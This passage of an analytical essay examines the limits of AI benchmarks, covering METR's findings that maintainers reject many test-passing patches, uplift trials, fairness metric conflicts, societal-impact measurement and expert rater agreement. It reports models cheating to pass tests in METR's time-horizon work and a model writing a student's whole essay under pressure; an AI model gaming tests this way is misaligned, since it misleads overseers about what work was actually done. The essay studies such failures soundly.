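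Maintainers have personal tastes and make mistakes, so they reject some patches for reasons that have little to do with the code. To allow for this, METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34 per cent of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50 per cent, meaning that they accept its patches half as often as the human-written ones.

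On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score. METR concludes that, even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points, so nearly a third of the unadjusted gap comes from maintainers' strictness about patches in general.

The baseline of 68 per cent is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, which gives it a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Within that margin, a model with a raw acceptance rate of 34 per cent could have an adjusted score from 42 to 62 per cent. METR also tried a more lenient standard, under which a patch counts as a success if the maintainer considers it more than 80 per cent of the way to acceptance, and the adjusted scores were again about half of the automated ones. The size of the gap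 is debatable, but it seems unlikely that any reasonable adjustment would remove it.

The mildest reason for refusal was poor code quality, for example when a patch was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Other patches damaged code elsewhere in the project, and some did not fix the problem at all, although they had passed every test. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals to basic functional errors. These reasons point to two separate weaknesses in the score. The tests were not designed to check whether code is easy to read and maintain, which matters to the people who will look after it, and some tests miss the functional errors they were designed to catch.

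METR stresses that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise their work. It does not claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could have solved many of the problems. The maintainers also couldn't use their projects' usual automated checks when reviewing, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

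METR may have overstated the gap, because it assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the automated tests. It checked this assumption on 27 problems, not chosen at random, and found a valid patch among the failures for only one. OpenAI's audit found faulty tests, however, so good patches may fail more often than METR's small check suggests.

The gap also varied between projects. It was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, so subtracting a standard amount would not correct a SWE-bench score. It is also unclear how today's models would do, because the newest one in the study is a year old. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, pointed out that AI capabilities double every three to six months, in which case even a tenfold shortfall would not last long. That is a good reason not to quote the 24-point gap as a fact about current systems, but it doesn't make the automated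 score more trustworthy, because the score could keep rising while the gap remained. METR found weak evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score.

### What people achieve with a system's help

Somebody else can inspect a finished patch, but the result of a system's advice depends on what people ask, understand and do next. A benchmark in which the model answers alone does not measure any of that.

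Andrew Bean, who also led the review of benchmarks, led a trial at the University of Oxford that compared how language models performed alone with how people performed when using them. The 1,298 participants from the general public read medical scenarios and had to say what the problem might be and what to do about it. Some consulted one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2 per cent. People using the models did no better than the control group on either task.

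*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable trial in a laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked on practical tasks. Half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other half could use only the internet. By then the best models were outscoring experts on some written biology benchmarks. The main outcome was whether participants completed a sequence of three tasks, and 5.2 per cent of those with language models did so, against 6.6 per cent of those without.

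Those percentages represent four and five people, too few to show very much. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have made no difference, or they may have more than doubled people's chances. The trial is better evidence against the very large effect that a reader of the benchmark scores might have expected. Specialists and experienced forecasters had also expected too much, predicting that 27 per cent of the people with models and 12 per cent of those without would complete the sequence.

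The medical trial is the stronger evidence against P3, because it compares the same models on the same scenarios, with and without a person in between. However, its models date from 2024, and those in the laboratory trial were current in mid-2025. Newer models may be better at drawing out what a patient has forgotten to mention, or at noticing that a novice has misunderstood. A hospital cannot learn how much a 2026 model would help its patients from either trial or from the model's exam results.

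### The judgement inside a number

Even an automated score may depend on a human decision. METR's best-known metric, the time horizon, is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which a model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR published time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model had cheated.

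If a model passes a test by cheating, an analyst might count the attempt as a failure because the model did not do the task. She might instead accept the grader's verdict and count it as a success, or exclude it because it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 are honest successes, 30 are successes by cheating and 30 are failures. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if the analyst excludes those attempts, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success.

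The effect on a time horizon is larger, because of the way METR calculates it. It fits a curve in which the log-odds of success, ln(s/(1 − s)) for a success rate s, fall steadily as tasks get longer:

ln(s/(1 − s)) = a − k log₂(t)

Here t is the length of the task, and k is how much the log-odds fall each time the length doubles. The time horizon is the length at which s is one half. The left side is then zero, so the horizon equals 2 to the power of a/k. If a different way of counting raises the log-odds by d at every length, the horizon is multiplied by 2 to the power of d/k. For example, raising s from 40 to 70 per cent adds about 1.25 to the log-odds, which makes the horizon nearly six times as long if k is 0.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest time horizon figure was more than twenty times the lowest, and METR did not regard the figures as robust.

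A program can apply any of these rules, but someone has to choose which one, and the choice depends on what the figure is for. A company that wants to delegate work will probably count cheating as failure, since cheating doesn't get the work done. Someone also has to decide what counts as cheating. If an agent reads a file the testers left behind, people who know the task can reasonably disagree about whether it broke the rules or was just thorough.

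### Goodhart's law

A score becomes a less reliable measure when the people who build the systems care about it, and not just the testers. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the version that most people know as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

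Part of the effect needs no bad behaviour at all. Suppose a developer trains many versions of a system and releases the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of real quality and an error, such as a lucky fit between that version and the questions. The winner will tend to have both high quality and a large error in its favour. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of a version with score x is

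m + r(x − m)

where m is the average for all versions and r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality. If quality and error contribute equally, r is one half. A version that scores 10 points above average is then, on average, only 5 points better. The developer has still gained something by choosing it, just less than the score suggests.

The calculation assumes that r stays the same, but developers can change it by trying to raise the score. They can do this by improving the system or by working on other things that affect the score, for instance by training the system on similar questions or in the same answer format. If the second way is easier, they will put much of their effort into it, and the score will keep rising while quality barely improves. The old relationship between score and quality came from systems that nobody had optimised for that score, so it is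 no longer a guide to quality.

Jacobs and Wallach describe how US school districts used a statistical model of teachers' effectiveness to distribute resources and decide who kept their jobs. In response, schools manipulated their scores and teachers taught to the test. Something similar can happen with AI benchmarks even when every developer acts in good faith. Bean and colleagues explain that researchers keep the techniques that do well on a popular benchmark and drop the others, so over the years the whole field becomes fitted to it. Models did significantly worse on new questions in the style of GSM8K than on the originals, probably because the originals were in their training data.

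Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, worry about where benchmarks steer developers. Most benchmarks measure what a system achieves alone. The paper cites research in which maximising solo performance made people and AI perform worse as a team, because people found it harder to predict when the system would be wrong. They would like developers to optimise for teamwork instead, but they see the same danger there. They argue that somebody has to establish that a measure of good collaboration tracks collaboration before anyone trains a system to do well on it.

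### When an imperfect metric is good enough

Defenders of benchmarks can accept all this and reply that most users don't need to know the true value of the property. They want to know which of two systems is better, or whether an update broke something. METR itself says it is not telling people to stop using benchmarks to compare models.

A biased score can still show which of two systems is better if the bias is about the same for both, just as a thermometer that reads two degrees too high still shows which of two rooms is warmer. If the systems have qualities q₁ and q₂ and share a bias b, they score q₁ + b and q₂ + b, so the difference between the scores doesn't depend on b. If each system has its own bias, the difference between the biases remains, and it can reverse the order when it is larger than the difference in quality.

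METR's study contains an example of both. Besides acceptance rates, it estimated each model's time horizon on SWE-bench, first with the automated grader's verdicts and then with the maintainers':

| Model | Automated grader | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older version) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
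| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet last or joint last on both measures. But GPT-5 drops from second place to joint last, because maintainers objected to the quality of its code much more often than to that of the Anthropic models' code. METR warns that these estimates are unstable, and the small differences in the last column may be noise. Still, the automated score would have been little help to a buyer choosing between GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

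Results from Desai and colleagues suggest that rankings are most reliable on capability benchmarks, which mostly put models in a similar order. Someone who wants a generally stronger model can probably rely on several of these benchmarks, even if none measures quite what its name suggests. Rankings on safety benchmarks depend far more on which benchmark the buyer picks, and can even be opposite. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on benchmarks that check whether a model also refuses harmless ones. A buyer who looked only at refusals of harmful requests might therefore end up with the model that is most frustrating to use.

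Checking for regressions, meaning things that got worse after a change, is easier still. The tester compares a system with its own previous version on the same questions, so most of the bias is likely to cancel out. If the hiring tool's agreement with the recruiters falls from 85 to 60 per cent after an update, something has gone wrong, however reliable the recruiters' verdicts are. Perhaps the new version can't read PDF files. But the test only catches faults that lower the score. If an update made the tool copy the recruiters' dislike of career gaps more closely, the score would rise and the change would look like an improvement.

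The reply doesn't cover decisions that need an absolute level, such as whether a tool is good enough to use at all. For those, Kulveit and colleagues would keep standalone benchmarks as a quick, cheap first screening and require tests with real participants before deployment. An employer choosing between two hiring tools could do something similar on a small scale. It could use the old verdicts to discard a clearly broken tool, then follow up the people it hires. The results would take a year or so, and the employer would still learn nothing about the applicants it turned away.

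## Why societal impact resists a fixed test

A hiring tool's societal impact includes its effects on the applicants it rejects and on people who never apply because they expect a machine to reject them. According to P4, effects like these depend on context and on values that no fixed criterion captures. Context and values pose different problems. Better data will help with context, though it may be expensive, but people with different values can agree on every number and still disagree about whether the tool did any good.

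### Five sources of difficulty

The same system can have different effects depending on where people use it and who they are. If one small firm uses a hiring tool that marks down career gaps, a parent returning to work loses one chance of a job. If every large employer in town uses it, she may lose her chance with all of them, even though the tool scores her application the same way each time. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, discusses the common worry that pupils will use AI systems to cheat on school assignments. Whether a particular use is cheating depends on the circumstances and on whom one asks. A program can count the essays that a model wrote, but it can't count the cases of cheating without data on what each teacher allowed.

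Most of the difficulty is in measurement. A tester could in principle try the system in every setting, but the number of settings grows quickly. Twenty uses, ten languages and five kinds of user make 1,000 combinations. At 300 cases each, the number needed to catch a one-in-100 failure, the tester needs 300,000 cases, and people who know the setting must write many of them.

Effects also fall unevenly, so an accurate average can still mislead. The Google DeepMind researchers mention data centres that take their cooling water from nearby sources. A national figure for water use doesn't show the effect on a town that shares its reservoir with one of them. Averages can also hide harm to particular groups of people. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) notes that tests for bias concentrate on the characteristics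 that US and United Nations guidelines protect, although harm also occurs outside those categories and where they overlap. Testing the overlaps leaves little data for each group. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands, and disabled or not, make 80 groups, so 1,000 job applications would supply an average of only 12 or 13 for each. Legal limits on collecting such information can also distort the sample, and the people who label the data don't always agree about who belongs to which group.

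More data and better labels would ease those problems, but an employer would still have to make value judgements about which of the 80 groups to compare and how large a gap is too large.

Some effects take years to appear. A student who has an AI system write his essays may earn good marks for a long time before anyone notices that he can't construct an argument. By then the company will have replaced the model several times, and the finding will apply to current models only if they behave in the same way. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) observes that risks can emerge at different stages of deployment, and therefore recommends a range of methods over a system's whole life. The delay limits expert judgement as well as automated tests. A panel may well forecast the effect on the student better than a program can, but it can't observe that effect before it appears.

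A further problem is that the effect of a system is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe a world without it. Say disabled applicants get 60 jobs in a town in the year before its employers adopt the hiring tool, and 50 in the year after. That looks like harm. But in a similar town that didn't adopt the tool, the number fell from 60 to 45, because the economy was shrinking. A common method, called difference in differences, subtracts one change from the other:

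(50 − 60) − (45 − 60) = 5

On this estimate the tool helped five more disabled people into work. The estimate assumes that both towns would have lost the same number of jobs without the tool, and a program can't check that from the four figures. Someone who knows that a charity opened a job centre in the first town that year would doubt the result. Once every town has the tool, there is no town without it to compare against. These are difficult problems of measurement, but two people with opposite politics should reach the same answer if they accept the same assumptions.

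People with different values can judge the same effects differently. If a hiring tool cuts the wait for a reply from six weeks to two days, but fewer people with career gaps get an interview, a graduate with rent to pay and a parent returning to work may accept both facts and still disagree about whether the change was an improvement. Solaiman and colleagues find the same difficulty in tests for sensitive content, such as violence or sexual material, because norms differ between cultures and there is no common standard to test against. They argue that measuring anything means adopting somebody's frame of reference. A survey could find out how many people share each view, but someone would still have to decide whose views count and how much.

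### When two measures of fairness conflict

A case from criminal justice shows that a dispute about values can persist even when measurement is perfect. Some American courts use software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared one such tool's mistakes about black and white defendants, and presented the differences as evidence of racial bias. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that such differences follow directly when a tool that meets an accepted standard of fairness is applied to groups that reoffend at different rates.

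The argument needs precision and recall, now applied to defendants whom the tool flags as likely to reoffend, and two further quantities. The base rate, p, is the share of a group who reoffend. The false positive rate is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway. Recall goes by its other name here, the true positive rate. In the 2017 version of the paper, Chouldechova connects them in one equation, which in these terms reads:

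false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

The equation follows from counting. Multiplying the base rate by the true positive rate gives the share of people flagged correctly. Precision gives the number of wrong flags for each correct one, and therefore the share of people flagged wrongly. Dividing that share by the share of people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate, so the other three quantities determine it.

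Take two groups of 1,000 defendants, with base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, and a tool whose precision and true positive rate are 80 per cent in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Others flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| True positive rate | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

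A judge can correctly say that a flag from the tool means the same thing in both groups, since four out of five flagged people in each group reoffend. A defendant in group A can reply, also correctly, that among people who will not reoffend, the tool is four times as likely to flag someone from his group as someone from the other.

The tool's makers can't satisfy both of them by adjusting it. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 5 per cent, the tool can wrongly flag only 25 people. If precision stays at 80 per cent, it can then flag only 100 of the 500 reoffenders, so it misses 400 instead of 100. The makers could instead let group B's false positive rate rise to 20 per cent, or 160 wrong flags. Even if the tool then caught all 200 reoffenders in that group, its precision there would be only 56 per cent, so a flag would be much weaker evidence that someone will reoffend in group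 B than in group A. The conflict goes away only if the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

In the data that Chouldechova analysed, the recorded reoffending rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If precision and the true positive rate were both 80 per cent in each group, as in the invented example, the false positive rates would be about 21 and 13 per cent respectively.

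Better data could help with part of the dispute. Records of reoffending are usually records of arrests or convictions, so a group that the police watch more closely will seem to reoffend more often than it does. Correcting that would change the base rates. Unless the corrected rates were equal, someone would still have to choose which metric to equalise, and so decide who suffers from the mistakes. A program can calculate every figure in the table in less than a second, but no one can make that choice from the figures alone.

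The choice also depends on what happens to the people flagged. Chouldechova points out that a tool without predictive bias can still have unequal effects, depending on how and where people use it. She works through a case in which high-risk defendants get stricter penalties. If a flag brought help with housing instead, the people flagged wrongly would receive help they didn't need, and few of them would complain. In hiring, a false positive is an unsuitable applicant who gets an interview. Applicants are more likely to care about the share of suitable people whom the tool rejects, which is 20 per cent in both groups with the numbers in the table. They might therefore be reassured by the same metrics that show an injustice in court.

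P4 is right that no criterion of fairness follows from the data alone, but people can choose one. If an employer or a legislature decides that suitable applicants from every group should have the same chance of passing, within a stated margin, a program can check every week whether they do. People then need to make the judgement only once for each kind of use, and again when circumstances change, instead of for every test.

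### What can be tested before anyone uses a system

Many AI models have no single use. The same language model may draft job descriptions, answer patients' questions and write code, so its developer can't test it in context until other companies decide how to use it. Solaiman and colleagues divide evaluations of social impact into two categories to address this problem. They developed these categories in workshops with about 30 experts from companies, universities, government and civil society, and in a later session with 30 more researchers.

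Base-level evaluations examine a system that has no predetermined application, including its training data and other components. Solaiman and colleagues list seven categories. Four concern the system's output: stereotypes and other bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, and leaks of private data. The other three concern building and running it: environmental costs, financial costs, and the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content.

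People- and society-level evaluations examine the system in use, across five categories: trust and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. Testing whether a model associates nurses with women is a base-level evaluation, while finding out whether that association keeps men from getting nursing jobs is a societal one. The environment appears at both levels, because a developer can calculate the emissions from training a model without knowing how it will be used, while the effects on a particular river depend on where the data centre is.

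The division is useful because it shows how much can be done without context, but even a base-level test involves disputable decisions. A program that looks for stereotypes may flag the statement that a certain population has a high rate of lactose intolerance, which may be true. Many tests for toxic language rely on Google's Perspective API, which rates how offensive a text is. Solaiman and colleagues stress that it is important to use the same version of such tools, and warn that tests without context give only narrow insights.

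The division also does not separate what a machine can test from what needs a person. The working conditions of content moderators are a base-level category, but questioning the model cannot reveal what the company paid them. To find that out, an investigator needs contracts and interviews, or the company's cooperation.

### What developers report

If P4 explained why there is so little evidence about societal impact, base-level evaluations should be common, since they don't depend on how people use the system. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025; published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) measures how common they are. It covers 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model, and 248 later sources, most of them entirely from outsiders. Annotators scored the detail of the reporting in each of the seven base-level categories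 from 0 to 3. A report got 0 if it left the category out, 1 for a vague mention such as "we check for bias", 2 for concrete results without a clear method, and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation and put it in context. Two annotators who scored the same 390 items agreed exactly on 85 per cent of them.

| Category | Release reports scoring above 0 | Results from outsiders |
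|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes and other bias | 33% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | 35% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0 |

The last row represents 15 of the 186 developer reports, or 8.06 per cent. Outsiders didn't supply the missing information, probably because only the developer knows who did the work and on what terms.

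Reuel and colleagues give an average score of 0.77 for developers and 2.64 for outside evaluators. They don't specify which developer reports the 0.77 covers, but it appears to include results published after release, because release reports alone average about 0.56 in their tables. (Release reports from academic developers also average 0.77, but that is a separate figure.) Late results are of limited use to a buyer. OpenAI, for example, published its first fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model.

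The comparison is also somewhat unfair to developers. A release report gets a zero for any of the seven categories it omits, while an outside study of bias seems to count only towards bias. Counting only the categories they covered, release reports average about 1.7, which narrows the outside studies' lead from about two points to about one. The study also included only peer-reviewed papers among the outside research, and those tend to describe their methods fully. A high score means only that a report is detailed, because Reuel and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the evaluations.

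Environmental costs are the best test of P4 here, because they are comparatively simple to measure and developers have shown they can do it. The quarterly figures in the study imply average scores of about 1.7 for models from 2022, 0.6 for those from 2023 and 2024, and 0.2 for those from the first three quarters of 2025. Measuring electricity didn't become harder in those years. Some of the fall may come from new developers that never reported such costs, but Reuel and colleagues also found that individual companies had become less forthcoming in general. Meta, for instance, reported its bias evaluations well for its first two Llama models but only vaguely for the most recent one in the study.

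The ten interviews, mostly with people who build or evaluate models at companies, non-profits and universities, help explain the decline. One company employee called the environment "a touchy subject" that firms avoid so as not to look bad. Another said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us", and that companies play down bias in the current political climate. Ten people recruited through the researchers' own contacts can't represent the industry, but their accounts are consistent with the figures.

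Incentives don't explain everything. Emissions depend on how the local grid generates electricity, and one interviewee said that some providers of computing power won't disclose even a data centre's postcode. Several interviewees also thought that most categories lacked good methods. An academic who develops evaluations called bias "very contextual", which is roughly P4. Reuel and colleagues also point to a lack of reliable methods for assessing privacy and moderation labour. A regulator who wants more evidence about carbon could therefore require developers to publish it, but would have to settle what to measure before requiring them to report on bias.

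### Measuring effects on many people at once

P4 would be harder to defend if we could measure a serious social effect at scale without convening a new panel for each system. Employment data come close to allowing this. Payroll records and labour-force surveys cover millions of people, including those who have never used an AI system. An economist can compare young workers in occupations where AI can do much of the work with young workers in other occupations, before and after the technology arrived, using the same subtraction as in the two-towns example. Once she has written the program, she can rerun it each month at little cost.

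A researcher first has to decide which occupations count as exposed to AI, and whether something else, such as a rise in interest rates, hit the same occupations at the same time. These decisions can change the result. The data also concern AI as a whole, or at best a broad type of system. A government might learn from them that graduates are finding it harder to get a first job, but an employer can't learn whether its own hiring tool is to blame.

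Records of how people use a system are more specific. An AI company can have a language model sort millions of conversations by subject, then count how many people ask for medical advice or help with homework and track how that changes over time. Unlike a benchmark, this measures what people do with the system outside a test. It doesn't measure what happened afterwards, such as whether someone who asked for medical advice went to a doctor, and it leaves out everybody who never used the system. The results also depend on which categories somebody chooses. "Help with homework" would group a pupil who wanted an explanation with one who wanted a finished essay, and a count of cheating would be difficult because teachers have different rules. Outsiders depend on the company for access to the records.

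A language model can also interview thousands of people, asking open questions, following up on unclear answers and sorting the replies into themes. This would take a team of human interviewers months. Interviews can reach people missing from the usage records, such as rejected applicants, and can reveal effects that nobody thought to count. But they measure only what people notice and are willing to tell a machine. A student who has lost the habit of planning essays may sincerely report that the system improved his writing. Researchers still have to decide whom to invite, what to ask, and whether a theme raised by three people matters more than one raised by 300.

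*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious attempt to turn effects on people into a repeatable test. ImpactBench has 809 metrics, drawn from 26 existing or newly submitted benchmarks. Each metric describes a behaviour that is either desirable, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, or harmful, such as encouraging them to withdraw from other people. For every metric, a language model writes three scenarios, each with one version for a teenager and one for an adult. Another model plays the user and talks to the system under test for up to six turns, often pressing it to misbehave. A third model reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. Testing ten systems produces 48,540 conversations.

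The ten systems showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1 per cent. They did worst on learning and skills, where they avoided harmful behaviour 16.3 per cent of the time. In one conversation, a simulated student under deadline pressure asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. The model first asked for the student's ideas, but eventually wrote the whole essay. It later refused to invent citations for the essay.

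No panel could have read all those conversations, and researchers can repeat the test on the next model without writing new scenarios. To that extent, ImpactBench is evidence against P4. It handles context by specifying details such as the user's age and circumstances, and values by stating which behaviours count as good.

The values in question are still open to dispute. A simulated user who had to choose between a safe job and a better one far from home grew tired of conditional advice and demanded a definite answer. GPT-5.6 Terra replied, "Turn down this offer." Archiwaranguprok and colleagues treat this as a failure, because the model made a decision that belonged to the user. Some users would say that it finally did what they asked. Totals depend on value judgements too. On avoiding harm, GPT-5.6 Luna came second of the ten when every conversation had equal weight, and fourth when every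 source benchmark did. (Luna was also the model that judged the conversations.)

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say plainly that ImpactBench measures behaviour that stands in for human impact, not the outcomes themselves. A model can pass a metric for supporting independence while its users become no more independent. The six-turn conversations are too short to capture dependency or the loss of a skill, which build up over months. Because the simulated users press the model hard, the failure rates aren't estimates of what happens in ordinary use. The benchmark also covers only people who talk to the system, so it leaves out the rejected applicant and the town with the shared reservoir.

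Experts contributed at every stage, proposing many of the behaviours, revising the metrics that a language model had drafted, and checking samples of the scenarios and verdicts. A separate panel of 19 outside experts then reviewed 18 of the 809 metrics. They found the example conversations an adequate test of the metric in 20 of 33 assessments, were unsure in ten and rejected them in three. The automated judge agreed with the majority of the experts in 83.3 per cent of cases, but only four metrics had enough reviewers per conversation to form a majority. If the figure comes from the 36 conversations for those metrics, its margin of error is about 12 percentage points. Having four experts rate nine conversations for every metric would take about 29,000 ratings, roughly 98 times as many as the panel produced.

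## What expert judgement adds, and how reliable it is

P5, the premise that only expert judgement can assess the properties that no fixed criterion captures, rests on the assumption that experts can assess them. A panel reviewing the hiring tool will always produce a report, just as a program will always produce a score. The employer still has reason to ask whether a second panel would have reached the same view, and how closely either view matches what happens to applicants. The answers depend on the kind of work the panel does.

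### Five tasks for an expert

Testers in Singapore's pilot needed experts at every stage, and the AI Verify Foundation says people tend to underestimate how much of the experts' time this takes. One early task is to choose which risks matter. Published lists of AI risks are long, but they don't cover which remarks about religion or race would offend people in Malaysia, so the supplier of a chatbot for public services there needs somebody who knows the country to identify them.

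Experts also set the standard. For the hospital's colonoscopy summaries, a doctor has to decide that the number of polyps matters more than the other facts. A programmer can then add a rule that a wrong count scores zero, and nobody has to ask her again until the guideline changes. Ready-made metrics involve similar choices. A metric called "faithfulness" may check that the source supports every statement in a summary, or only that it contradicts none of them. An invented but plausible detail would fail the first check and could pass the second.

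Experts can also notice things that nobody has listed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but researchers identified the cues by taking them through particular incidents. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a checklist based on adult patients would have been misleading. The researchers later turned the cues into a training programme for new nurses.

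Experts have to weigh considerations that have no common unit, as when a hiring tool gives all applicants faster replies but leads to fewer interviews for people with career gaps. They also interpret results. If an airport's chatbot starts to refuse more questions, staff who know what it is supposed to answer can judge whether it has become more careful or just less useful. Someone may be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other, so evidence of how well they do one doesn't show how well they do the other.

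### Measuring agreement

The simplest check on expert graders is to give two of them the same outputs and compare their verdicts. Suppose each of two raters passes 180 of 200 outputs:

| | Second rater passes | Second rater fails |
|---|---|---|
| First rater passes | 165 | 15 |
| First rater fails | 15 | 5 |

They agree on 170 outputs, or 85 per cent, which sounds good. But if each had passed 90 per cent of the outputs at random, they would have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent, by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With pₒ for observed agreement and pₑ for chance agreement, it is

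κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ) = (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table shows why 0.17 is a fair measure of agreement between the two raters. Each failed 20 outputs, but they had only five of these in common, and failures are what matter in a safety test. If each rater had passed half of the outputs, the same 85 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

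Kappa can be low even when raters agree on almost every output, if nearly all the ratings fall into one category. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning in court decisions, encountered this "kappa paradox". If both raters pass 98 per cent of outputs, for example, chance agreement is 96.08 per cent. Kappa is then 0.23 when they agree on 97 per cent of outputs and slightly below zero when they agree on 96 per cent, a difference of two outputs in 200. The basic version of kappa also treats all disagreements as equally serious. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) points out that two doctors who give closely related diagnoses therefore count as disagreeing completely.

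Researchers therefore use several statistics related to kappa. Weighted kappa treats a near miss as less serious than a large gap. Krippendorff's alpha can handle more than two raters, and researchers commonly look for a value above 0.67. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the outputs. None of these statistics measures accuracy, so recruiters who all mark down candidates for career gaps can show high agreement even if their judgements are wrong.

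### Agreement in recent evaluations

Several recent studies report how well their experts agreed. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers graded language models' reasoning against a detailed tree of the legal issues in each case. Clinicians rated the safety of 90 simulated conversations in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), and two experts rated emotional support from language models in *What Users Cannot See* (2026). In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians marked answers to clinical questions, and in *MATRI* (2026), three medical professionals rated a maternal health assistant's advice. Experts in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) scored conversations for skills people need at work. Reported agreement was lowest in *Expert Evaluation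 and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), where three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages.

| What the experts rated | Agreement beyond chance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning, with an issue tree | 0.87 | *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* |
| Safety in conversations about suicide | 0.77 | *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* |
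| Emotional support: soothing, reframing, endorsing | 0.80, 0.69, 0.40 | *What Users Cannot See* |
| Clinical answers: correctness | 0.61 | *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* |
| Clinical questions: difficulty | 0.21 | same study |
| Conflict resolution and project management | 0.45 to 0.64 | *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* |
| Maternal health advice: correctness, local fit, communication | 0.45, 0.37, 0.14 | *MATRI* |
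| Mental health responses, eight factors | 0.09 to 0.30 | Jafari and colleagues |

The table cannot be used to rank professions, because the studies used different statistics and some were small. *MATRI*'s figures, for example, come from 59 answers, and the 95 per cent range for "endorsing" runs from 0.04 to 0.64. Comparisons within a study are safer, and they show that the same experts can agree fairly well on one question and hardly at all on another. Physicians mostly agreed on whether an answer was correct but not on how hard the question was. The maternal health experts agreed more on the medicine than on the tone.

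Experts seem to agree much more when the criterion is already settled. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners graded 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. They disagreed mainly on three answers for which the regulation gave no clear solution, and their alpha on the other 12 was 0.73. This is a problem for P5, because experts are least consistent on the open questions where, according to P5, we need them most.

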